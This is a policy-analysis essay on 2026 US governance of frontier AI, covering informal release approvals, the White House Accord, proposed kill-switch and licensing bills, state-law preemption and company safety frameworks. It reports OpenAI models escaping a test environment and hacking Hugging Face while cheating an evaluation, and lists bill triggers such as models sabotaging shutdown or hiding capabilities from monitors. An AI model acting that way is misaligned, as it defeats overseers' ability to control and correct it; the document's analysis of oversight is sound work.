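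The developers were already cooperating before the June letter, so it cannot account for all of this. In May, sources at leading companies told Axios that they recognised the need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps" (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)). The letter gave them a much better idea of what those steps could be. It also suggests a qualification to Ayres and Braithwaite's point about the television station. A regulator may hesitate to take a station off the air permanently, but an official who can remove a product for three weeks and then restore it has a drastic power that he can practically use.

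A major release probably now needs informal approval, in that a sensible developer would not go ahead over an official's objection. The evidence is strong for GPT-5.6, because the developer itself described the government's request, and weaker for other models. Companies may also submit to reviews for their own benefit, such as free testing by people with access to classified information. The strength of the requirement will stay uncertain until a developer releases a model after being asked to wait.

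It is even less clear whether the approvals make models safer. The government has not published what it tests or what would make it refuse approval, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 during the 12 days between the preview and the approval. A check on release also misses dangers inside the company. Two weeks after the approval, OpenAI disclosed that a version of GPT-5.6 and an unreleased model had escaped an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

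It is also unclear how independent the reviewers are. The Commerce Department manages the reviews, but staff at its testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe or a delay is unjustified now has to say so to people much closer to the president.

### The White House Accord

Trump has also sought promises in public. On September 29, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign.

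The accord fits on one page. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to establish four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The layers had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed on some with the administration in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

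| Layer | What it is for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Formed by December 31 |
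| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by December 31, with no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three and see that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by January 31 |

The Accord is almost certainly the same document as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, both report that the six companies signed the Joint Commitment. Duball describes the same meeting, signatories and four points.

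Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The signatories left open the possibility of a law, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both described the accord as a start. David Sacks instead presented it as an achievement in itself (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

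The sentence about codifying the steps is the closest thing in the accord to a backstop, but it falls well short of one. It includes no date, no test for whether the voluntary steps have failed, and no draft of the rules that would replace them. The threat of legislation was also weak that day. Trump opposes a federal AI law, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on the subject. In the compliance condition, p was therefore close to zero, at least for a law.

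The Super Intelligence Force, which now oversees the accord, is slightly more threatening. Trump created this task force in early October under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). In its first action, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, it told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

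Congress has given the task force no power to impose penalties, but its members run agencies that can. Its 120 days end in the first half of February, soon after the companies' last deadline. A company that hasn't hired an auditor by then will look bad just as the task force is deciding what to recommend to the president. The task force can use this to put real pressure on companies, but only if it wants to. One vice chair, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, belongs to a group in the administration that Curi describes as wary of slowing development.

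Curi also reports that another vice chair, Scott Kupor, and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to the board carry consequences under securities law that rival government oversight. The argument has some merit. If an auditor warns the board that a company's controls don't work, and the company keeps telling investors that they do, shareholders can sue for fraud. A written report also makes it much harder for directors to claim ignorance.

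However, securities law protects investors from being misled, and a company can comply by disclosing the danger. Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A shareholder who read that warning would struggle to claim later that they were misled about the risk, but the disclosure doesn't make anyone outside the company safer. Securities law also puts less pressure on a company without public shareholders. OpenAI said on the day of the signing that it would delay its own listing.

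It will be easy to check whether a developer has hired an auditor by December 31, but that won't show whether it can pass an audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and it decides how much access to give because the accord sets no minimum. The deadlines don't specify what happens if the auditor finds that the controls have failed. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, had a similar gap. A published audit that exposed a developer's failings would be a better early sign that the accord is working. Until then, the accord shows that the president can get six rival companies to agree to the same terms, which would be useful if he wanted them to accept stricter ones.

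### Flexible or arbitrary

Officials defend this approach by saying that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. Kupor told Curi that the worst thing the government could do is regulate on the basis of "a static set of knowledge" and then suffer the unintended consequences. Some evidence supports this view. The EU spent years on standards that arrived late, whereas the Commerce Department acted on a jailbreak within hours of deciding to. Officials also improvised a sensible way to lift the June controls, by testing whether Anthropic's fix worked. A statute written in 2024 might have required them to measure the computing power used in training, which had nothing to do with the problem.

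Critics on the left and the right reply that nobody can tell a justified restriction from a vindictive one. Londoño (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers speech that the Constitution protects. An official who must approve a model's release could ask for changes to what the model says. The Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine officials making such demands in secret, given the administration's order against "woke AI". It also imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing it to the other party, or delaying one company's release while approving that of a rival in which the president's family has invested.

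These abuses are hypothetical, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the June controls may have been legitimate. There is a fair case that they were, since they followed a specific finding about a specific model and ended once Anthropic dealt with it. The February measures, by contrast, had no technical trigger, and Judge Lin found that they were probably retaliatory. But both episodes involved the same company, less than four months apart, and the administration has published neither its standards nor the framework it finished in August, so outsiders can't rule out that the June letter continued the February dispute.

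This matters for safety as well as fairness. A developer that expects punishment for its politics whether or not it fixes jailbreaks gains less by fixing them, since it can't rely on the government to hold back in return, which Halfteck calls the "inverse promise". Secrecy also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about what they find. The June shutdown began when researchers testing a model's safeguards got past them. If a finding like that can take a product offline for three weeks, with no hearing and no clear standard, some companies will test less or share the results with fewer people.

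The government could remain flexible with less discretion than it has now. An official can act within hours and publish the reasons the following week, and a company can obey an order at once and challenge it afterwards. Export-control law makes such a challenge unusually difficult. Anthropic could go to court in March because the procurement statutes allowed it, and within three weeks a judge had blocked part of the government's action. In June it had no comparable route, so it negotiated and accepted whatever terms the commerce secretary was willing to sign.

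## What would the proposed laws add?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. The models were trying to cheat on an evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), and OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Neither the government's pre-release checks nor the export controls it had used against Anthropic in June were designed for a model that escapes during testing.

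Two days later, House members introduced two bills that would let the government stop a model. The text of one, the AI Kill Switch Act, is dated July 13, so its sponsors had a draft before OpenAI's announcement, although Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the bill to the hack. The other, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a discussion draft from June. The hack drew attention to both bills, and stricter proposals followed in the autumn.

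None of these proposals is law. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Powers to stop a model

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What officials could stop | Timetable | Status in early December 2026 |
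|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (original) | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary | Development, internal use or release | Orders take effect on delivery; main rules due 180 days after enactment | Introduced July 23 |
| MONITOR Act | Any planned release of an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Release | The developer waits for approval | Senator Adam Schiff announced it on December 3 |
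| SAFE AI Act | A model that misses federal standards or looks unacceptably dangerous | Commerce secretary | Release, with emergency orders to halt | Emergency powers almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident such as loss of control | Homeland security secretary | A running model, or users' access to it | Main rules due 90 days after enactment | Introduced July 23 |

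The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place more duties on larger developers. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A company above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need regular assessments by a government-licensed private verifier. The verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. This would give verifiers a reason not to compete by being lenient.

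The backstop would be the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders. An order would have to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the restrictions and any fix that would be enough. It could cover a whole model or only certain users and uses. According to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final one would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. A developer would have to obey as soon as it received the order, and review would come afterwards. Anthropic had none of these assurances in June and had to negotiate to learn what would satisfy the government.

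The trigger is harder to defend. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face hack caused no harm on that scale, so the secretary would have had to argue that it pointed to something much worse. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would not have to act. Bank regulators had the same discretion before the financial crisis and often failed to act.

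Two details of the original bill would weaken it over time. The regulator could raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so it could not adjust for better algorithms. The bill also counts a risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use this test to justify a very large risk.

Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it less prescriptive than MONITOR and SAFE because it contains no binding federal safety standards, though it would let the government block dangerous models. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one.

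MONITOR would create a full licensing system, in which a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues see this as writing the Trump administration's current practice into law. One improvement is that developers would know which office to apply to and under which statute. The drawbacks are that each release would depend on an agency with a small staff, and that approval would come too late for dangers that arise during testing, as in July.

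SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private verifiers instead. Embedded evaluators might not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, since it happened during a test, but they could have told the government about it without waiting for OpenAI to do so. They would also need access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and some might adopt the company's point of view after months of working in its offices.

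The delay is the biggest problem with SAFE. If Congress passed it in June 2027, most of it would not take effect until December 2028. Before then, the secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model, but would lack the standards meant for judging whether a model is unsafe. A short list of interim rules in the statute, like those Congress wrote for hazardous waste, would give developers something to comply with.

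### The kill switch

The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is narrower. The bill would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the sponsors' summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at market prices.

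The homeland security secretary could order such a company to act after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), these are the covered incidents:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
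- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It escapes control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by loosening its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

Three of these don't require any harm, so officials could act before people were hurt. But the last is extremely broad. Models often do things nobody intended, so a secretary looking for a reason to act against a particular company could probably find one. The requirement that an order be proportionate to the incident would help, though a court would have to decide what counts as proportionate.

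The definition may also be too narrow to cover the event that made the bill famous. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were being tested at the time. The department could argue that a test ends once a model attacks another company. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which supports that reading, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". Without the exemption, developers might stop looking for dangerous behaviour for fear of having to report it. Congress could keep the exemption but end it when a model affects systems outside the test.

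A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The order would have no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it. Like the Northern Ireland backstop, the bill describes how its restrictions begin in much more detail than how they end.

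A developer that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, or roughly $55 million a day. A company with that revenue that kept its models running would lose a little over a third of it to the maximum fine. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

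When setting the rules for shutdown, the secretary would have to consider requiring that businesses be able to switch to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This modest idea may be the bill's most useful, because a shutdown would do much less damage to hospitals, banks and government offices if they could switch. In the bargaining example, enforcing the default would then do less harm to the public, which makes the threat more credible.

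A British amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down. This could work even if a developer refused to cooperate or had lost control of its systems, because the data centre's operators could cut the electricity. But one data centre may serve thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the dangerous model, so a minister would think hard before shutting it down. A shutdown would also do nothing about copies running in other countries. The power makes sense as a last resort if an order to the developer fails, but a threat to use it over a missing safety report would not be believable.

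Shutdown powers can make a company switch off a model on its own servers, but the company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Kill Switch Act directs the secretary, when deciding which companies to cover, to consider how they make their weights available, but for an open model, intervention is useful before the weights are published.

### What happens if the regulator is late?

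A regulator that tests every frontier model will sometimes miss a deadline. OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation would let a developer release its model if CAISI doesn't finish testing in time, while under a licensing system such as MONITOR's, the developer would have to wait.

When a regulator doesn't act, American law lets some activities go ahead and blocks others. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and if the authorities do nothing, the merger can go ahead. A company with a new drug can't sell it until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, however long that takes.

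OpenAI's design sets a firm deadline, so officials cannot block a product by ignoring it. That is a serious advantage when companies already suspect the government of favouritism. A company that is refused a licence must be given a reason, which a court can examine, but it has little to appeal against if the official never responds. The deadline also lets customers plan.

Suppose a month's delay does 10 units of harm in total, and releasing an untested model has a one in 1,000 chance of doing 50,000 units. The expected harm from release is 50, so waiting is better. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm is 5 and release is better. Nobody can estimate that probability to within a factor of ten for a new frontier model. The models that miss the deadline would also be riskier than average, because the ones that take longest to test are likely to be the most capable or the most unusual.

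The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint on related grounds. It argues that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so the requirement would mean little until the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. CAISI's staff is small, so allowing developers to release after the deadline could amount to allowing release without a meaningful check.

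The default also affects whether CAISI gets those staff. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer benefits if the agency is too weak to finish its tests, and can benefit further by sending its data late. Under licensing, the developer would want Congress to fund the agency properly and would answer the agency's questions quickly. The hazardous waste hammer created the same incentive as licensing.

The institute also questions the blueprint's reliance on a market of private assessors that doesn't exist yet. Because there are only about five frontier labs to assess, it thinks a government team could do the testing faster and more independently. SAFE would use roughly that approach, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would have federal examiners work alongside private firms. Finally, the institute objects that the blueprint covers liability for severe harm in a single principle, even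 though that liability is supposed to give the other duties consequences.

Licensing seems the better default for the few models that could cause a catastrophe, but only if the regulator has enough staff and a court can deal with unreasonable delay. For other models, a deadline like OpenAI's would do less harm than a queue for approval. A law could also pause the deadline when a developer withholds information, or let officials extend it once if they publish their reason. Merger authorities already do something similar when they ask for more documents. If the extra time ran out, the law might let the developer make a limited release to vetted users.

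### Who has to go to court?

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. According to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), a company spokesperson said the bill would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the results, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. The government would find it much harder to block a release under this draft than under the other proposals.

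To stop a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case of its own, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to either of them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists several other objections:

- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
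- The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress.
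- The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

The best defence of the draft is that Anthropic's experience in 2026 gave it reason to want a judge involved. A judge found that the Pentagon had probably retaliated against the company, and it had no practical way to challenge the June export controls. Hashim also thinks the draft's provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research are better than FRONTIER's.

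But a court can protect a company even if it reviews an order after officials have acted. If a model were attacking other companies' computers, ARI's 72-hour emergency order would let officials stop it immediately and justify the order in court by the end of the week. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to prepare their case while the attack continued, though a judge could rule within hours of receiving it.

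ARI's three days is very little time to gather evidence about a capability nobody has seen before, especially if the developer holds most of that evidence. Officials might not use the power for fear of losing in public, or they might go to court with a weak case and lose. FRONTIER's 45 days would give them enough time, but a developer could lose a whole product launch over a suspicion that turned out to be wrong. A week or two might be a reasonable compromise if the developer had to hand over its test results immediately.

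The one-sided instruction to judges is the hardest part of Anthropic's draft to defend, because judges ordinarily weigh the harm of doing nothing as well as the harm an order would cause. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

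### Limits on AI that builds AI

Most of these proposals concern the danger a finished model poses. Some would also limit how developers use AI to speed up their own research. The worry is that each model will help build a better one so quickly that neither the company nor the government has time to check the results.

Dario Amodei has set out five principles for legislation. He would have developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. If a company produces a new frontier model every six months, Amodei's wait would keep its newest model out of research for a third to a half of that time. The company could still use the previous model, so the slowdown would depend on how much better the new one was.

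A fixed wait is simple because it doesn't require anyone to measure how dangerous a model is. It would also bind every developer equally, so none would fall behind by being careful. An inspector could check compliance against a company's records of how its staff use the model. But the wait would end on schedule whatever testers had found. The rule also needs a workable definition of helping to build a successor. It would clearly cover an engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in the training code, but it is less clear whether it should cover one who uses the model to summarise a research paper.

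SAFE would give officials more discretion. CAISI could require a developer to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and keep to them. It could also require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research and call SAFE the first bill to tackle the problem directly. CAISI could adapt its requirements as the technology changed, but it would have to decide what rate of growth is safe, and there is no accepted way to do that. A government would also be tempted to use the power to slow down a company it disliked.

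The two ideas could work together. A short statutory wait would apply to everyone, and CAISI could extend it for a particular model if tests turned up a serious problem. The power to extend the wait would serve as a backstop, and it would give a developer with good safeguards a reason to complete the tests early.

### Preemption as a bargaining chip

If Congress passes nothing, state laws will remain and probably get stricter. The companies would prefer a single national rule. In November 2025 President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. People who want strong federal powers can therefore offer preemption of state law in exchange. Jung argues that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government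 involved.

The proposed federal preemption of state AI laws narrowed between June and July. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have broadly suspended state AI laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought the preemption was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good as written. The sponsors responded in July with FRONTIER, which would displace state rules only on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the verifiers' reports and sue developers under the federal law.

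Accounts differ on which state laws the July bill would override. Policy Gradients, which supports the bill, says it would override new state laws, while Hashim thinks it would also override those that California, New York and Illinois have already passed. Future laws matter more to developers, because the existing ones require little beyond what the largest companies already do.

The sponsors also moved closer to the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft's list of critical safety incidents left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. The July bill includes them, as state law does.

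By December, MONITOR, SAFE and the revised FRONTIER all left stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". This also avoids a gap in regulation under SAFE, because state law would continue to apply during the 18 months before most of the federal rules began. But these bills offer the industry much less. Trade groups are still pressing for preemption, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November, and a bill without it may struggle to win the Republican votes it needs.

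The compliance condition explains how much replacing state laws is worth as a bargaining chip. Suppose a federal law with blocking powers would cost developers 25, and the state laws it replaced would have cost them 40. Developers should support the federal law. But if they expect the administration's task force to defeat half of the state laws in court, the cost of having no deal falls to 20, and they should oppose the federal law. A federal deal therefore becomes more attractive to the industry as states pass strict laws, and less attractive as courts strike them down. If the federal bill leaves the state laws in force, it adds 25 to developers' costs.

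Both sides also have reasons to wait. Democrats will control Congress from January, so they have less need to accept a Republican bill now. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some in the party feared Republicans would push one through after the election and before the new members arrived. They thought a Senate bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar was a long way from a deal. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would trade blocking powers for preemption and impose a duty of care on AI companies. Republicans can wait too, because the administration's task force may weaken the state laws in court and Trump could veto a bill he disliked. While both parties hold out for better terms, developers keep releasing models under state laws that give no official the power to stop them.

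Preemption is a poor trade if it takes effect before the federal rules do, or if nobody can strengthen those rules later. Anthropic's draft has the second problem, because it would remove the states' power without letting Commerce replace it. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Hashim, argues that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time. The three-year limit on preemption in the June draft was a better idea than its critics acknowledged, because state laws would have automatically taken effect again if Congress had not acted further. A stronger version would start preemption only when the federal standards were in force and end it if the regulator stopped enforcing them. Developers would then have a reason to help the regulator finish its standards and, later, to defend its budget.

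## Can companies bind themselves and press one another?

While Congress debates, American developers mostly write their own conditions for halting a model. Under the usual if-then commitment, a developer whose model reaches a certain capability must stop work until a certain safeguard is in place. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model with enough knowledge of biology to help someone build a weapon. At that level, the company would have to add stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

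An attraction of this backstop is that the developer can end the pause by finishing the safeguard, without anyone's permission. Its weakness is that the developer also judges whether the model has reached the capability and whether the safeguard is good enough.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, describing levels 2 and 3 in detail but leaving level 4 and above largely undefined until the company knew more about future models. As late as May 2025, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

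The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces it through the versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be binding.

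The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records other changes. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first activated level 3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Some of the reasons were sensible. The three-month cycle, for example, had left teams too little time to improve their tests. But each change also made the policy easier to comply with.

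The policy did affect what Anthropic built. To meet level 3, the company developed classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, at what it says was reasonable cost. This account is the company's own, but it is plausible because the policy gave many separate teams a shared requirement to meet before a launch. The threat of a pause worked much as the waste hammer did on EPA, by giving people a deadline they could meet.

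The higher levels were different. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the promise to pause. It gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
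- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

The company also argued that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

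In the compliance condition, c is the cost of the safeguard and D is the cost of the embarrassment from breaking the promise. Meeting Level 3 cost the company less than the embarrassment would have. Level 4 might have meant a long halt, which would probably have cost it more than any embarrassment. A promise backed only by reputation is therefore weakest for the most dangerous models, because their safeguards are the most expensive.

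The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous, and asks how far it broke promises to people who had relied on them. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic, though their first reaction was negative. But they argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger that might have moved governments to act, whereas a report that admits high risk and justifies a release anyway will attract much less attention. They also think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it really believes that only collective action can solve the problem.

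Williams and Freund's strongest point in Anthropic's favour is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs. Using the exception instead would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little to the risk. They conclude that it was better to admit the constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep.

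That seems right about honesty, but it doesn't explain why the promise was so easy to remove. The board can change the policy after consulting the company's outside trustees, and it can publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic could have required the trustees' consent, or six months' notice, for any change that weakened a commitment. Either would have made the promise harder to abandon while still letting the company correct real mistakes.

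### What the other frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. One criterion was a clear policy to halt development when safeguards fall short. Four companies scored 50% on it, and the other eight scored 25% or less.

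| Company | What it promised | What weakened the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To pause training of more capable models | Vaguer about models already in use |
| OpenAI | To "halt further development" at its highest risk level | Nothing about withdrawing a released model |
| Meta | To stop development if safeguards failed | Applied only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| xAI | That it "may" temporarily shut a system down | Optional, and only for risks that were "material and unjustifiable" |

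These were the best four, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise. Meta's is especially easy to escape because it doesn't apply if a rival has already released a model that could enable the same attack. Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company weigh how much risk its model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. If every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

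The study covers companies' documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents say. Still, xAI's case suggests why the wording matters. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. So far, it is hard to attribute much weakening to the rewrite, because xAI and Google DeepMind had already loosened their frameworks in 2025. Unlike Anthropic, they didn't explain why. Since then, companies have promised more about oversight than about stopping. The White House Accord, for instance, calls for controls and audits but sets no condition for halting a model.

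### Who can hold a company to its word?

Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under laws such as SB 53, so violating the Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law. The main checks on promises beyond the legal minimum are a company's own governance bodies and the outsiders it grants access.

| Who | What they can stop | Has it happened? |
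|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | It can refuse to approve some risk reports, and it helps choose the board | No publicly known case |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The release of a model | Its chair has declined to say |
| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Breaches of the conditions OpenAI accepted in 2025, by going to court | No publicly known case |
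| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | They can only report what they find |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose a majority of its directors. The Trust has its most direct power over a model when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its own risks with those its rivals already pose. The board and the Trust must then both approve the risk report, as Williams and Freund explain. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of any risk report and to veto the company's choice of reviewer.

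These powers have limits. If the Trust refused to approve a report, the board could change the policy after consulting the Trust, without needing its approval. The trustees could respond by replacing directors, but that would be drastic and slow. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it also disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement.

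OpenAI's committee has a more explicit power, partly because the company needed two state attorneys general to accept its restructuring. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which may pursue a public mission as well as profit, and some of its funding depended on the change. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charities and could have challenged the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to challenge it if OpenAI met certain conditions.

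Under those conditions, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors. When they decide questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own release standards. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but can't be a member of the board.

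This is the strongest internal power to stop a release at any frontier developer, but outsiders know very little about how the committee uses it. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could delay a release until the company took further precautions, but he would not say whether it ever had. The committee's independence is also limited, since nearly all the foundation's directors sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. Like the government's pre-release reviews, the committee's power comes too late to stop a model from escaping during testing.

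The attorneys general can enforce the agreement's conditions, but it doesn't let them order a model off the market. Delaware's attorney general is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance. Their leverage was greatest before the restructuring, when refusing approval would have cost OpenAI money it badly wanted. They used it well, getting permanent rules in exchange for a one-time approval, but they no longer have that approval to withhold. Most other developers aren't controlled by a charity, so state officials have no similar leverage over them.

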